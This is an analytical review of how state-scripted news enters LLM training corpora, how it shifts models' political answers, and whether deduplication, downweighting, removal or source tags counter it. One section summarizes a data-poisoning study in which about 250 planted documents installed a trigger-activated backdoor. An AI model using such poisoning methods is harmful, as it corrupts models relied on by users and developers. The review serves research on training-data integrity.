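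Shared wording is stronger evidence of coordination than a shared story and stance, because independent writers rarely produce the same wording. Suppose, with invented figures, that two coordinated sites share a story and a stance 90% of the time and two independent sites do so 30% of the time. Finding such a match multiplies the odds of coordination by 3. If coordinated sites share a 50-word passage half the time and independent sites do so once in 10,000 times, finding that passage multiplies the odds by 5,000. Chance can't explain a match that long, though both sites may have taken the passage from a syndicated article.

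Matches across thousands of stories strengthen the evidence of coordination, which is probably how the Metric Media sites were detected. But the evidence grows more slowly than it would if the matches were independent, because two unconnected conservative sites will repeatedly make the same choices.

NETINF assumes that exactly one other site influenced each site that takes up a story, but its links do not necessarily show copying. The average delay between the supposed source and the supposed copy was 38.4 days, far longer than a newspaper would normally wait to reprint an article, so many of these "copies" may be two sites returning to a long-running subject. The links are useful for choosing which sites to investigate, and in the Metric Media case the sites' ownership confirmed the connection.

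### Do reworded copies still act as repetition?

Deduplication misses reworded copies, which matters little unless a model learns something extra from them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* tests whether it does by planting 100-token passages, along with altered copies, in the training data of four small models. The researchers then measured how many exact copies would have left as strong a memory of the original passage as the altered ones did. A score of 1 means an altered copy counts as much as an exact one, and 0 means it has no effect.

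| Change to the copy | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| 10 random tokens inserted after every 20 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The first two rows cover a range of models, and the rest cover only GPT-Neo 1.3B. Lightly edited copies clearly act as repetition. Paraphrases have a much weaker effect, which grows with the number of word sequences they share with the original. Meaning seemed to matter little. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones garbles a passage, but the resulting copy still had an effect of 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases.

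Combined with the word-survival model, these results suggest that deduplication can leave an edited campaign with a greater effect than a verbatim one. A pipeline keeps one copy of a script that forty newspapers print verbatim with no other text on the page. It will probably keep all forty if each paper changes a tenth of the words. If each edited copy has 0.6 of the effect of an exact copy, the forty together would have the effect of about 24 exact copies. This assumes that the effects add up and that results for 100-token passages also hold for whole articles.

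Altered copies are common in real training data. The researchers took 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a corpus already deduplicated at the document level. They searched 5% of the corpus and scaled up the results to estimate that each passage had about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits of the original. Even deleting every repeated run of 50 tokens would leave about 2,500 copies per passage within 20 edits. Few of these copies are likely to be scripted. One source was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that are nearly identical except for the name and a few facts.

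Larger models may respond more to meaning. Kazdan and colleagues examined the gradient, the direction in which training on a document would change a model's internal numbers. They took 1,000 web documents, altered each one by dropping words, changing characters or translating it into Chinese, French or German, and compared the gradients of the original and altered versions. In weaker models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more similar than those of two unrelated English documents. In more capable models, the gradients of the two versions were consistently more similar than those of unrelated documents.

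In their simplified theory, if a fraction r of the training signal comes from meaning, then n rewordings of one text carry as much independent information as n / (1 + r(n − 1)) separate texts. With r at 0.05, forty rewordings count as about 14 separate texts. With r at 0.5, they count as about 2, and they mostly push the model in a direction it has already been pushed.

The two findings are compatible. The first study measured memory of exact wording, and a paraphrase does little to help a model recite the original sentence. Gradients can also reflect what a text is about. But Kazdan and colleagues did not test whether a large model trained on many rewordings of a claim becomes more likely to repeat it. They couldn't train models large enough to recognise rewordings, so their own training runs, on models of at most 344 million parameters, used exact repeats instead.

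Spiesberger and colleagues come closer to such a test. They trained Olmo 3 on 125 questions from a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, using either exact copies or reworded versions with worked answers. Both raised its accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while training on texts that had similar embeddings but weren't equivalent barely changed it. The model improved just as much on the half of the benchmark it hadn't seen, so it must have learned how to handle that type of question, not just particular answers. This shows that rewording needn't weaken what a model learns from a text, at least when the text teaches a method and the training is concentrated on it. The result may not apply to a news script, which doesn't teach a method and is scattered through a pretraining corpus.

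## How much does scripted text change what a model says?

Scripted text can affect a model only if the model trained on it, and companies don't publish the training data of their leading commercial models. The search of CulturaX, an open corpus, showed that wording from state-coordinated media is common there. Waight and colleagues used the other five studies in their 2026 *Nature* paper to test whether commercial models have memorized such wording, whether training on it changes a model's answers, and whether commercial models answer as if they had trained on it.

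### Completing official phrases

For Study 2, the researchers used a statistical method to pick the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text, plus 1,000 general phrases typical of the other text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its continuation with the real ending. They counted a phrase as memorized if they could turn one ending into the other by changing less than 40% of the characters. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, and their rates for these phrases were at least as high as for the general ones.

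The researchers deliberately chose the phrases that a model was most likely to have memorized, so these rates do not mean that the models can recite 3% to 10% of Chinese state media. The 40% limit is also loose. One phrase ended by referring to countries that want to develop faster while keeping their independence. A model instead referred to countries that want to develop while keeping their own unique culture, and this counted as a match. A model could produce that ending by learning the official style, without memorizing the sentence. Halving the limit to 20% removed about half of the matches. The remaining matches are better evidence of memorization, as are the cases in which models reproduced randomly chosen three-sentence passages from widely printed scripts.

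*Memorization Evidence*, a page on the researchers' website, repeats the test on ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and finds higher rates. Changes in method may explain part of the increase. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and the program accepted a match anywhere in the output. But the models still completed state phrases more often than general phrases, which were tested the same way.

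### Why repetition matters

Models memorize mainly text that is repeated in their training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If forty newspapers print the same script and deduplication doesn't remove the copies, a model could therefore be much more likely to recite that script than any one of forty different articles.

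*Hubble* (2025) later added two qualifications. Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted passages into the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The models memorized a passage less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus, and they could forget passages that appeared only early in training.

Waight and colleagues think repetition probably explains why models memorized the state phrases, but their own counts cast some doubt on this. In a 5% sample of Chinese CulturaX, the first half of a typical state phrase occurred 89 times, compared with 3,469 times for a typical general phrase. The general phrases also had more predictable endings. If repetition in CulturaX determined what models memorize, the models should have completed the general phrases far more often than the state phrases. One possible explanation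 is that many of the general phrases are website disclaimers, which companies may filter out while keeping news and official documents. In that case, CulturaX is a poor guide to how often each phrase appears in a company's own corpus.

### Training a model on scripts

Study 3 is the only one of the six that changed a model's training data and measured the result. The researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model trained on very little Chinese, and trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese text. They then gave every copy the same training in following English instructions and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a model not trained on the additional Chinese text.

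After training on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model's new answer was more favourable than its old one almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. Those examples contained at most 3.3 million tokens (up to 512 each), which is tiny for a pretraining corpus. The table shows how each model answered "Is China an autocracy?" after the researchers continued to 64,000 examples.

| Additional training text | Answer |
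|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General web text, with close matches to state media removed | Yes, led by the Communist Party |
| Non-scripted news from state-controlled newspapers | No, it has a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a "people's democracy" |

All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so the 80% figure is not the effect of scripting alone. Any Chinese text would have caused some of that shift, as would any article in a state-controlled newspaper. Comparing scripted with non-scripted news controls for much of this, because the researchers took both sets from the same 46 newspapers and matched them by broad topic, year and length. Scripted news still had the larger effect, which is the best evidence that scripts influence a model more than ordinary controlled news does.

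However, the matching was coarse. Two articles could match because both were about local politics, even if one praised a Party congress and the other covered a road repair. Some of the remaining difference may therefore come from subject matter.

The 80% figure also measures only how often answers became more favourable, so a slightly warmer adjective counts the same as a reversal. Individual answers can be misleading too. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the model trained on non-scripted news mentioned that candidates need government approval, while the model trained on general web text praised a "multi-party system".

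### What the experiment can't show

The researchers describe Study 3 as showing a plausible mechanism, because their training differed from a company's in several ways.

They saved computing time by using low-rank updates (LoRA), which restrict how training can change a model. If one of the model's tables of numbers has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary training can adjust all 25 million entries separately. At rank 32, LoRA leaves those entries fixed and trains two narrow tables with a total of 320,000 entries, whose product is added to the original table. Lowering the rank to 8 made little difference to the results. The researchers didn't compare either version with full training, so it isn't clear whether LoRA made the effect larger or smaller.

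The order of training probably exaggerated the effect. Llama 2 saw the scripts after all its other pretraining text, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents have more influence. In a company's pretraining run, scripts would normally be scattered among billions of other pages. Llama 2 had also seen little Chinese text to counterbalance the scripts. The researchers found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, so the result isn't limited to one model, but that model is also small by current standards.

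The proportion of scripted text matters even more. In the scripted condition, all of the additional text was scripted, whereas 1.64% of Chinese CulturaX documents matched state-coordinated media, and most of those seemed to share only passages with it. None of the three conditions mixed a small share of scripts into ordinary Chinese text, so we can't predict from the experiment how much a model's answers would change if the share of scripts in its corpus rose from 1% to 2%.

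Later training can also weaken the effect. When the researchers translated the instruction examples into Chinese, the additional news changed the answers less. Commercial models go through far more of this training, some of it in Chinese.

### The same question in Chinese and English

In Study 3, scripts changed answers to Chinese questions more than answers to English ones. If commercial models had trained on similar text, their answers should also differ between the two languages. To test this in Study 4, the researchers asked each question in both languages and translated the answers so that both were in the same language. A judge then chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language each had originally been in.

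In a preregistered test of GPT-3.5, nine research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% for other questions. The researchers then had language models judge a larger set of questions:

| Model | Chinese-prompt answer more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

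Within each company, the larger model had the wider gap. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

The gap remained when Study 5 repeated the comparison with 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question sites. But only about 1.7% of a sample of Chinese-language ChatGPT conversations concerned Chinese politics, and about half of those were requests to write something, such as a school essay. So any influence on readers may come as much from these texts as from direct answers to political questions.

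According to *Model Audit*, another page on the researchers' website, nine newer models from five companies all gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese. This version used six judges and left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. Those made up over a fifth of the questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The gap between languages is an imperfect measure of slant, because it can be small either when a model has no slant or when it has the same slant in both languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English answer only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly pro-China. *Cross-Model Audit*, which compares models in the same language, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer at about 40 times the average.

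### Thirty-seven countries

Study 6 looked for the same pattern outside China. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, because one country's media probably supply much of the text in such a language. For each country, they asked four models about 134 questions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index.

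Where the press was less free, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power than answers in English. Where it was freest, the two were similar or the national-language answers were less favourable. The pattern held with other measures of media freedom. It did not generally appear when the researchers asked about the United States, so models being more polite in certain languages doesn't fully explain it. *Cross-National Audit* reports the same relationship in newer models.

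This is a correlation across a modest number of countries, only ten of which fell into the two least free categories. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in wealth and in how much of their writing is online, and either difference might affect a model's answers.

A count of state media in training data partly supports the researchers' explanation. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched the FineWeb corpora for pages from state and public media. These pages made up 8.3% of the Turkmen text, 5.3% of the Kazakh and 3.4% of the Turkish. Turkmenistan, Kazakhstan and Turkey are all among the ten less free countries in Study 6. But the share for Chinese was only 0.2%. The count identified pages by web address, so it missed state text copied onto other sites, the source of most of the CulturaX matches.

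Li and colleagues also found that giving a model a country's state media through retrieval moved its answers on territorial disputes towards that country's claims. A chatbot that searches the web could therefore give different answers in different languages without any influence from training data.

### Other explanations for the language gap

People may write more favourably about their own country in their own language without government instruction. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests, for example, that Turkish documents more often support Turkey's claims in the Aegean, while Greek documents more often support Greece's. The general web text in Study 3 also made answers more favourable to China, which is consistent with this.

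Waight and colleagues reasonably reply that scripted news had a larger effect than other Chinese text, and that ordinary patriotism should also produce a gap in free countries, where Study 6 found none or a reversed one. But neither point isolates the effect of scripting in commercial models. Censorship removes criticism from Chinese websites, so even unscripted text may be more favourable than it would otherwise be. Studies 4 to 6 are evidence about state control of the media as a whole, which includes scripting.

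Another possibility is post-training, the later stage in which a company teaches a model how to answer. Bladon and Bent's *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026) compared seven open models before and after this stage by describing conflicts between two countries and asking which had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral on China before post-training, but afterwards its odds of siding with China were about 18 to 1. Post-training moved six of the seven model families in the direction associated with their makers' countries or regions, although only Qwen ended up clearly pro-China.

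This seriously challenges the idea that a model's geopolitical bias comes straight from its pretraining corpus. Post-training explains the gap between languages less well. All seven models already leaned slightly more towards China in Chinese than in English before post-training, though two of those readings are doubtful. Post-training did not significantly widen the gap on average. It also can't explain the differences in Study 3, because every copy of the model received the same instruction training. Bladon and Bent also accept that the models may have had biases before post-training that the multiple-choice test didn't bring out.

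*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) likewise suggests that post-training is not the main cause of the gap. In tests of models that process both images and text, answers used the Chinese state's framing 15.98% of the time in Chinese and 5.85% in English. The effect of language was nearly the same across Chinese and non-Chinese model families. Overlapping web data could easily produce such similar gaps, while different companies' post-training would be unlikely to do so by coincidence.

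Models may also have learned to be cautious about countries with strict speech laws. *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes tests in which Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models for political criticism such as protest flyers. The models refused 34% of requests about five restrictive countries and 14% of those about five freer ones. Laws against insulting the monarch came up often in Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. Refusals can't explain the whole language gap, because the gap remained when the researchers excluded refusals from the newer audits. But a cautious model might also soften an answer without refusing, and these audits couldn't distinguish the effect of such caution from the influence of state media.

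Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that media control best explains all six. Their argument is reasonable for the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect in commercial models is unknown because nobody outside the companies can train one of these models with and without the scripted text.

### Why 250 documents isn't the answer

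In a much-quoted paper from October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Each planted document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

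The number probably stays constant because the trigger appears only in the planted documents. A larger corpus adds no examples of different text following the trigger, which could counteract the planted ones.

A shift in opinion, by contrast, has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, without a trigger, and ordinary words such as "Communist Party" already occur in huge numbers of documents that influence the model in different ways. If a campaign publishes 250 pages on a subject, they make up 0.025% of the total when the corpus has a million other pages about it, but 83% when it has only 50. The campaign's share of the pages probably matters more for opinions than the number of pages does, although no one has tested this by mixing scripts into a corpus in different proportions.

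The 250-document result may therefore be a better guide to obscure subjects, such as an invented scandal about a minor official, where a campaign's pages could be nearly all of the training text on the subject. It doesn't mean that 250 articles could change what a model says about China's government.

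## Should flagged text be removed or given less weight?

Suppose a detector has correctly identified a script that forty newspapers printed. The developer can keep all forty copies, a few, one, or none. How much this choice changes the model's training data depends on how much other text the corpus has on the subject and how many scripts the same author placed there.

The table uses invented figures for a corpus that also has 160 unscripted articles on the subject. In this example, all the articles are equally long and each script ran in 40 newspapers.

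| What the developer keeps | Scripted share, one script | Scripted share, thirty scripts |
|---|---|---|
| All forty copies | 20% | 88% |
| All forty at half weight | 11% | 79% |
| Five copies | 3% | 48% |
| One copy | 0.6% | 16% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Cutting forty copies of a single script to one achieves nearly as much as deleting them all. But if one author wrote thirty scripts, keeping one copy of each still leaves that author with 16% of the text, because deduplication doesn't remove the author's other articles. Most developers already deduplicate, so for plain reprints they only have to decide whether to delete the last copy. When the script is embedded in longer pages, MinHash usually misses the copies, and all forty pages stay.

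### The case for removal

The main reason to delete a script before training is that its effect is hard to undo. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove the influence of particular training text from a finished model without damaging it. They also point out that training separates text from its source, so someone who reads a chatbot's answer can't tell that a ministry wrote the argument.

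Filtering can keep some kinds of knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from learning biology related to weapons. They had a language model draw up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on such biology, then flagged training documents that contained at least two of the terms. Their stricter filter deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training data and 9.36% of those in a shorter final phase. Their milder filter treated the main data the same way, but in the final phase a small classifier checked the flagged documents and judged nearly half of them acceptable, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that phase's documents.

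The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the target biology but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning the subject from up to 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Filtering took less than 1% of the total computation.

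This is strong evidence about the effects of removing a subject from the training data, but a script filter would remove text from a particular author. A model can't learn a laboratory technique without text that describes it, but it can pick up a favourable view of a government from many kinds of text. In the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues, even Chinese web text that didn't closely match state media had this effect. Deleting scripts might therefore reduce a slant without eliminating it.

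O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, so removing scripts from training data wouldn't stop a chatbot from using scripts it finds by searching the web.

### What removal would cost

Deleting every document that matched state-coordinated media would remove only 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, but a much larger share of those on political topics, including up to 24% of the documents on a Party plenum. Most matching documents seem to share only passages with a state article, so much of the deleted text would be other people's writing. A developer could delete only the shared passages, though this would leave gaps in the documents.

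O'Brien and colleagues checked for damage to unrelated abilities, but removing scripts is more likely to damage related knowledge. A model trained without Party communiqués will have trouble reporting what a Party meeting decided or recognising an official phrase in an essay. Removing scripts would also remove almost all Chinese newspaper coverage of COVID-19 from the weeks before Wuhan's lockdown.

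Filters can also discard far more good text than intended. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that a common set of quality rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text on the technical web pages the developers had chosen for training.

Removal is easiest to justify for a network like Pravda, which mostly repackages material available elsewhere. Removing scripted text from ordinary websites has greater downsides, so a developer needs to be more certain of each flag.

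### Can bad text make a model easier to correct?

There is some evidence that training a model on bad text helps it avoid producing such text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the small open model Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum whose posts they treated as almost entirely toxic. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25%.

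They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. The table shows the models' average toxicity, from 0 to 100, on prompts from the ToxiGen dataset.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
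| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The 4chan text made the untreated model more toxic but made every treatment in the table work better. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's prediction error from 2.62 to 3.23. Weak steering raised it only to 2.65 and still left the 4chan model less toxic than the strongly steered clean model.

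Li and colleagues attribute this to how models represent concepts. When a model has more concepts than internal dimensions, the directions representing them must overlap, so intervening on one affects others. They measure a concept's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other concept. In a toy model with four dimensions and 12 features, rare features became less entangled as they added examples of those features. More toxic text may similarly give toxicity a more distinct direction.

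This probably doesn't carry over to scripted news, and Li and colleagues leave other kinds of text to future work. A model can often recognise abuse from the words alone, but a scripted rainfall report may read exactly like an independent one. A model might learn a direction for official Chinese style, but steering away from it would also affect people who write that way without being told to.

The benefit also depends on the treatment. Without it, the 4chan text raised toxicity from 41.4 to 49.5. A developer who leaves scripts in a corpus and does nothing else should expect the same kind of result. Developers can measure toxicity with existing classifiers, but they have no agreed way to measure how neutral an answer about China's political system is.

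The two experiments also had different goals. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model that lacked certain knowledge, while Li and colleagues wanted one that could recognise what to avoid. The second goal suits state media better, because people have good reasons to ask a chatbot what the Chinese government says.

### Whose scripts count?

Anyone who removes scripted text has to decide whose scripts to remove. Waight and colleagues avoid the word "propaganda" because people can use it as a political weapon against media they oppose. They studied states because states have the most powerful media institutions, but say their argument also applies to companies, interest groups and religious denominations. A newspaper chain that orders all its papers to run the owner's unsigned editorial is publishing scripted text too.

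Even a rule that applied to everyone would have uneven effects, because a developer can remove only the scripts that somebody has identified. Researchers have a large reference set for China, for example. Suppose two governments each have 100,000 scripted articles in a corpus, and a developer can find 90% of the first government's articles but none of the second's. After removal, the second would have ten times as many articles left as the first, perhaps only because its orders never leaked.

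Neither filtering text by political origin nor leaving the corpus alone is neutral. One reason to reject such filtering is that companies have already run into trouble over the politics of their models. Waight and colleagues mention a change that steered xAI's Grok towards a particular political topic, and Google's suspension of Gemini's images of people after complaints about historical inaccuracy. But the unfiltered corpus is already skewed, because governments give their text away while many established publishers are restricting access to theirs. Censorship also removes criticism before a crawler can find it, and deleting scripts wouldn't bring that criticism back.

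A developer can more easily defend a rule about copying than a rule about politics. Counting every text once, however many outlets printed it, treats Xinhua, the Associated Press and a newspaper chain alike, and nobody has to decide which of them publishes propaganda. But the rule only addresses repetition, so someone who wrote thirty different scripts would still have written 16% of the text in the opening example.

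### Giving copies less weight

Downweighting can reduce repetition without deleting any pages. If a text has N copies and each gets a weight of 1/Nᵃ, together they count as N¹⁻ᵃ documents. Forty copies count as forty documents when a is 0, about six when a is 0.5, and one when a is 1.

A developer can apply the weights by training on each copy less often, or by training on every copy but reducing how much each one affects the model. The second method keeps each newspaper's own introduction and changes in the training data, but the developer has to pay to process all forty pages.

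He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, proposed a scheme that doesn't need to count copies. It gives less weight to documents with predictable wording:

1. A program counts four-token sequences across the corpus and uses them to estimate the probability P of each token, given the three before it.
2. It calculates a document's commonness, p = (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_L)^(1/L), where L is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean, so long documents don't score lower merely for being long.
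3. It sorts the documents by commonness into 20 groups and gives group k a sampling weight of C × (1/pₖ)ᵀ. C makes the weights add up to 1, and T controls how much they differ.

The researchers chose T so that the least common group had about ten times the weight of the most common. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on 12 tests was 36.78% without treatment, 37.38% with MinHash deduplication, and 38.55% with SoftDedup.

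The deduplicated version had also gone through extra cleaning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deduplication. That version also did better than SoftDedup on two tests of factual questions. But reweighting helped even on corpora that were already deduplicated, where models matched the ordinary model's prediction accuracy with 26% to 39% fewer training steps.

Common wording is a poor indicator of scripting. Forty copies of an article barely change the sequence counts in a corpus of billions of pages, so a scripted report on unusual rainfall could keep most of its weight. An article full of stock official phrases would probably lose weight whether a ministry, a county clerk or a student wrote it. He and colleagues didn't test either case. The range of weights is also limited. Forty copies at a tenth of full weight still count as much as four full-weight documents.

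### Which copy should survive?

A developer who keeps one copy must also choose which one. The *K2-V2* developers preferred documents from curated collections to those from Common Crawl, and newer documents to older ones. The Beam developers rank near-duplicates by source and quality, and break ties by fixed rules. For identical code files, they favour the copy from the project with more stars and forks, which are signs of popularity on code-sharing sites.

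These rules affect whether anyone can trace a script, though not how often the model trains on it. A Xinhua article is easy to identify if the surviving copy comes from Xinhua's website, but it looks independent if the copy comes from a machinery manufacturer's website. Preferring newer copies probably makes the origin harder to trace, because reposts appear after the original. A developer could instead keep the copy from a known state outlet if there is one, and otherwise keep the earliest copy. This would take little effort and preserve a clue to the text's source.

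### Repeating text that has many copies

Some developers do the opposite of downweighting and show the model widely copied text more often. They treat the number of copies as a rough sign of quality, since people tend to preserve and repost useful pages. The *K2-V2* developers reduced each cluster of near-duplicates to one document, then repeated that document according to the size of the cluster:

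| Copies found | Times the model sees the document |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| 6 to 100 | 5 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| Over 1,000 | 10 |

They based these numbers on judgement and small preliminary experiments, then used them for a model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 12 trillion tokens. In the ordinary web portion of the training mix, documents with 6 to 100 copies supplied about 22% of the text. Dividing each group's share by its weight suggests these documents would have supplied about 7% without repetition.

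Penedo and colleagues object that such weights favour the most-copied documents, which they found to be generally of lower quality. The K2-V2 developers themselves report that clusters of 1,000 or more usually contain templates such as disclaimers. This had little effect on their mix, because documents with more than 1,000 copies made up less than 0.01% of it.

For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues used their quality filters to set the weights, a procedure they call rehydration. They calculated how often the filters removed documents with each number of copies. The number of copies with the lowest removal rate gets a weight of 10, any number with a removal rate above the overall rate gets 1, and the rest fall in between. With linear interpolation, the formula for those in between is

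weight = 1 + 9 × (g − r) / (g − m)

where r is the removal rate for that number of copies, g is the overall rate and m is the lowest. If r were 30%, g 40% and m 20%, the model would see the document 5.5 times on average. In most of the languages they checked, the filters removed the most text at the two extremes, among documents with no copies and those with a great many.

Rehydration generally raised benchmark scores in tests on nine languages, including some in which deduplication alone had helped little. But Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks don't measure bias, so higher scores don't show whether the models became more favourable to any government.

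*Mix, MinHash, and Match* treats a document's presence in more than one corpus as a sign of quality, because each corpus's filters kept it. The researchers merged several web corpora in each of three languages, then kept only the documents found in at least two of them. In the table, 0 is the score for guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Language | Best single corpus | Merged and deduplicated | In at least two corpora |
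|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |

Requiring agreement helped in Arabic, made almost no difference in Turkish, and did slightly worse than plain merging in Hindi. The votes are also less independent than they look. CulturaX incorporates the multilingual version of C4, for example, so a document that appears in both may get both votes from one original collection.

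### Would these schemes amplify scripts?

None of these tests measured scripted text, so the answer has to be inferred. Under the K2-V2 weights, a script with forty near-identical copies would appear five times in training, and an independent article with no copies would appear once. In the opening example with a single script, the script would make up 5 of 165 articles, or 3%. This is about five times its share under plain deduplication, but much less than its 20% share if all the copies stayed.

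FineWeb2's rule could raise the share to 10 out of 170, or about 6%, if texts with forty copies had the lowest removal rate. Popular agency stories would get the same boost, so scripts would gain most on subjects that independent outlets cover in their own articles.

Agreement between corpora can also favor widely printed text, even though it counts datasets instead of newspapers, because an article in forty newspapers has forty chances to enter each dataset. Suppose two corpora each independently have a 10% chance of including any given page. Both would include an article with one copy 1% of the time, and at least one copy of the forty-newspaper article 97% of the time. The real corpora aren't independent, but the advantage for widely printed text could still be large.

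Forty copies of a text might be repeated captures of one page that stayed online for years, or an article that forty newspapers printed on the same day. Staying online for years is better evidence that readers found a page useful. Instead of counting copies, a developer could count the months in which a text appeared, though scripted articles in permanent newspaper archives would still get high counts.

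Another option is to set weights by quality and ignore the number of copies. The Beam developers sorted English web text into 20 quality tiers, discarded the bottom 11, and repeated the best of the rest about twice. This was roughly 10% more compute-efficient than sampling the remaining tiers equally. Weighting by quality doesn't reward copying, but a well-edited script could still score highly.

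Nobody has yet tested how the same model's answers about politics and knowledge of what the state says change when its training corpus keeps all copies of known scripts, keeps one copy of each, downweights the copies, or removes them all. The Llama 2 experiment compared different kinds of text, and the tests of reweighting and repetition measured general abilities. For plain reprints, keeping one copy is still the most defensible default, because it removes most of the repetition and preserves the record of what a government said.

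## Can labelling text by its source work better than removing it?

Deleting a government's scripts from training data leaves a model with less information about what the government said. A developer can instead keep the scripts and tag them with their source, hoping that the model can then report an official position without repeating it as fact. Experiments show that models can use such tags, but they provide much weaker evidence that a tag stops a model from adopting the claims in the tagged text.

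### How a model trains on tagged text

The simplest tag is a line placed above the document. Here is an invented example:

> Source: Hebin Daily. Likely origin: provincial government. Same text in 31 newspapers.
>
> Heavy rain fell across the province on Tuesday, and officials moved 4,000 residents to higher ground.

In training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. If m is the tag and x₁ to x_L are the tokens of the article, then

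loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | m, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The sum covers only the article, so the model reads the tag but doesn't learn to produce it. The tag still helps the model predict the article's text. After the tag "provincial government", for instance, praise for the rescue effort becomes more likely and a complaint about a burst dam less likely. The model can therefore associate the praise with a type of source, instead of learning only that articles about floods tend to praise officials.

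When the model is in use, it should give the state's version of events if a state newspaper's tag comes before the prompt, and an ordinary answer if there is no tag.

However, a model that has seen only tagged text does badly without a tag. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tagged documents with their domain names. When they kept the tags throughout training, the model averaged 50.3 on ten tests without tags, compared with 55.7 for a model that had never seen a tag. Their method, MeCo, therefore uses tagged text for the first 90% of training and plain text for the last 10%.

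### What tags do for ordinary abilities

With the untagged final phase, the average rose to 56.7. Gao and colleagues trained this 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, while a standard model needed 240 billion to reach the same score. They saw gains on three web corpora and in models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, but they ran each experiment only once.

Replacing each domain name with a random string worked equally well. The tag apparently doesn't need to be meaningful, as long as all pages from the same source share it.

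Other researchers have had mixed results. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They tagged 90% of the documents with the full web address throughout training. After 60 billion tokens, the tagged model matched the standard model trained on all 100 billion, but only when each test prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the final scores were almost the same, at 46.9 and 46.7. MeCo itself gave no improvement in their tests, perhaps because they used different data and testing software.

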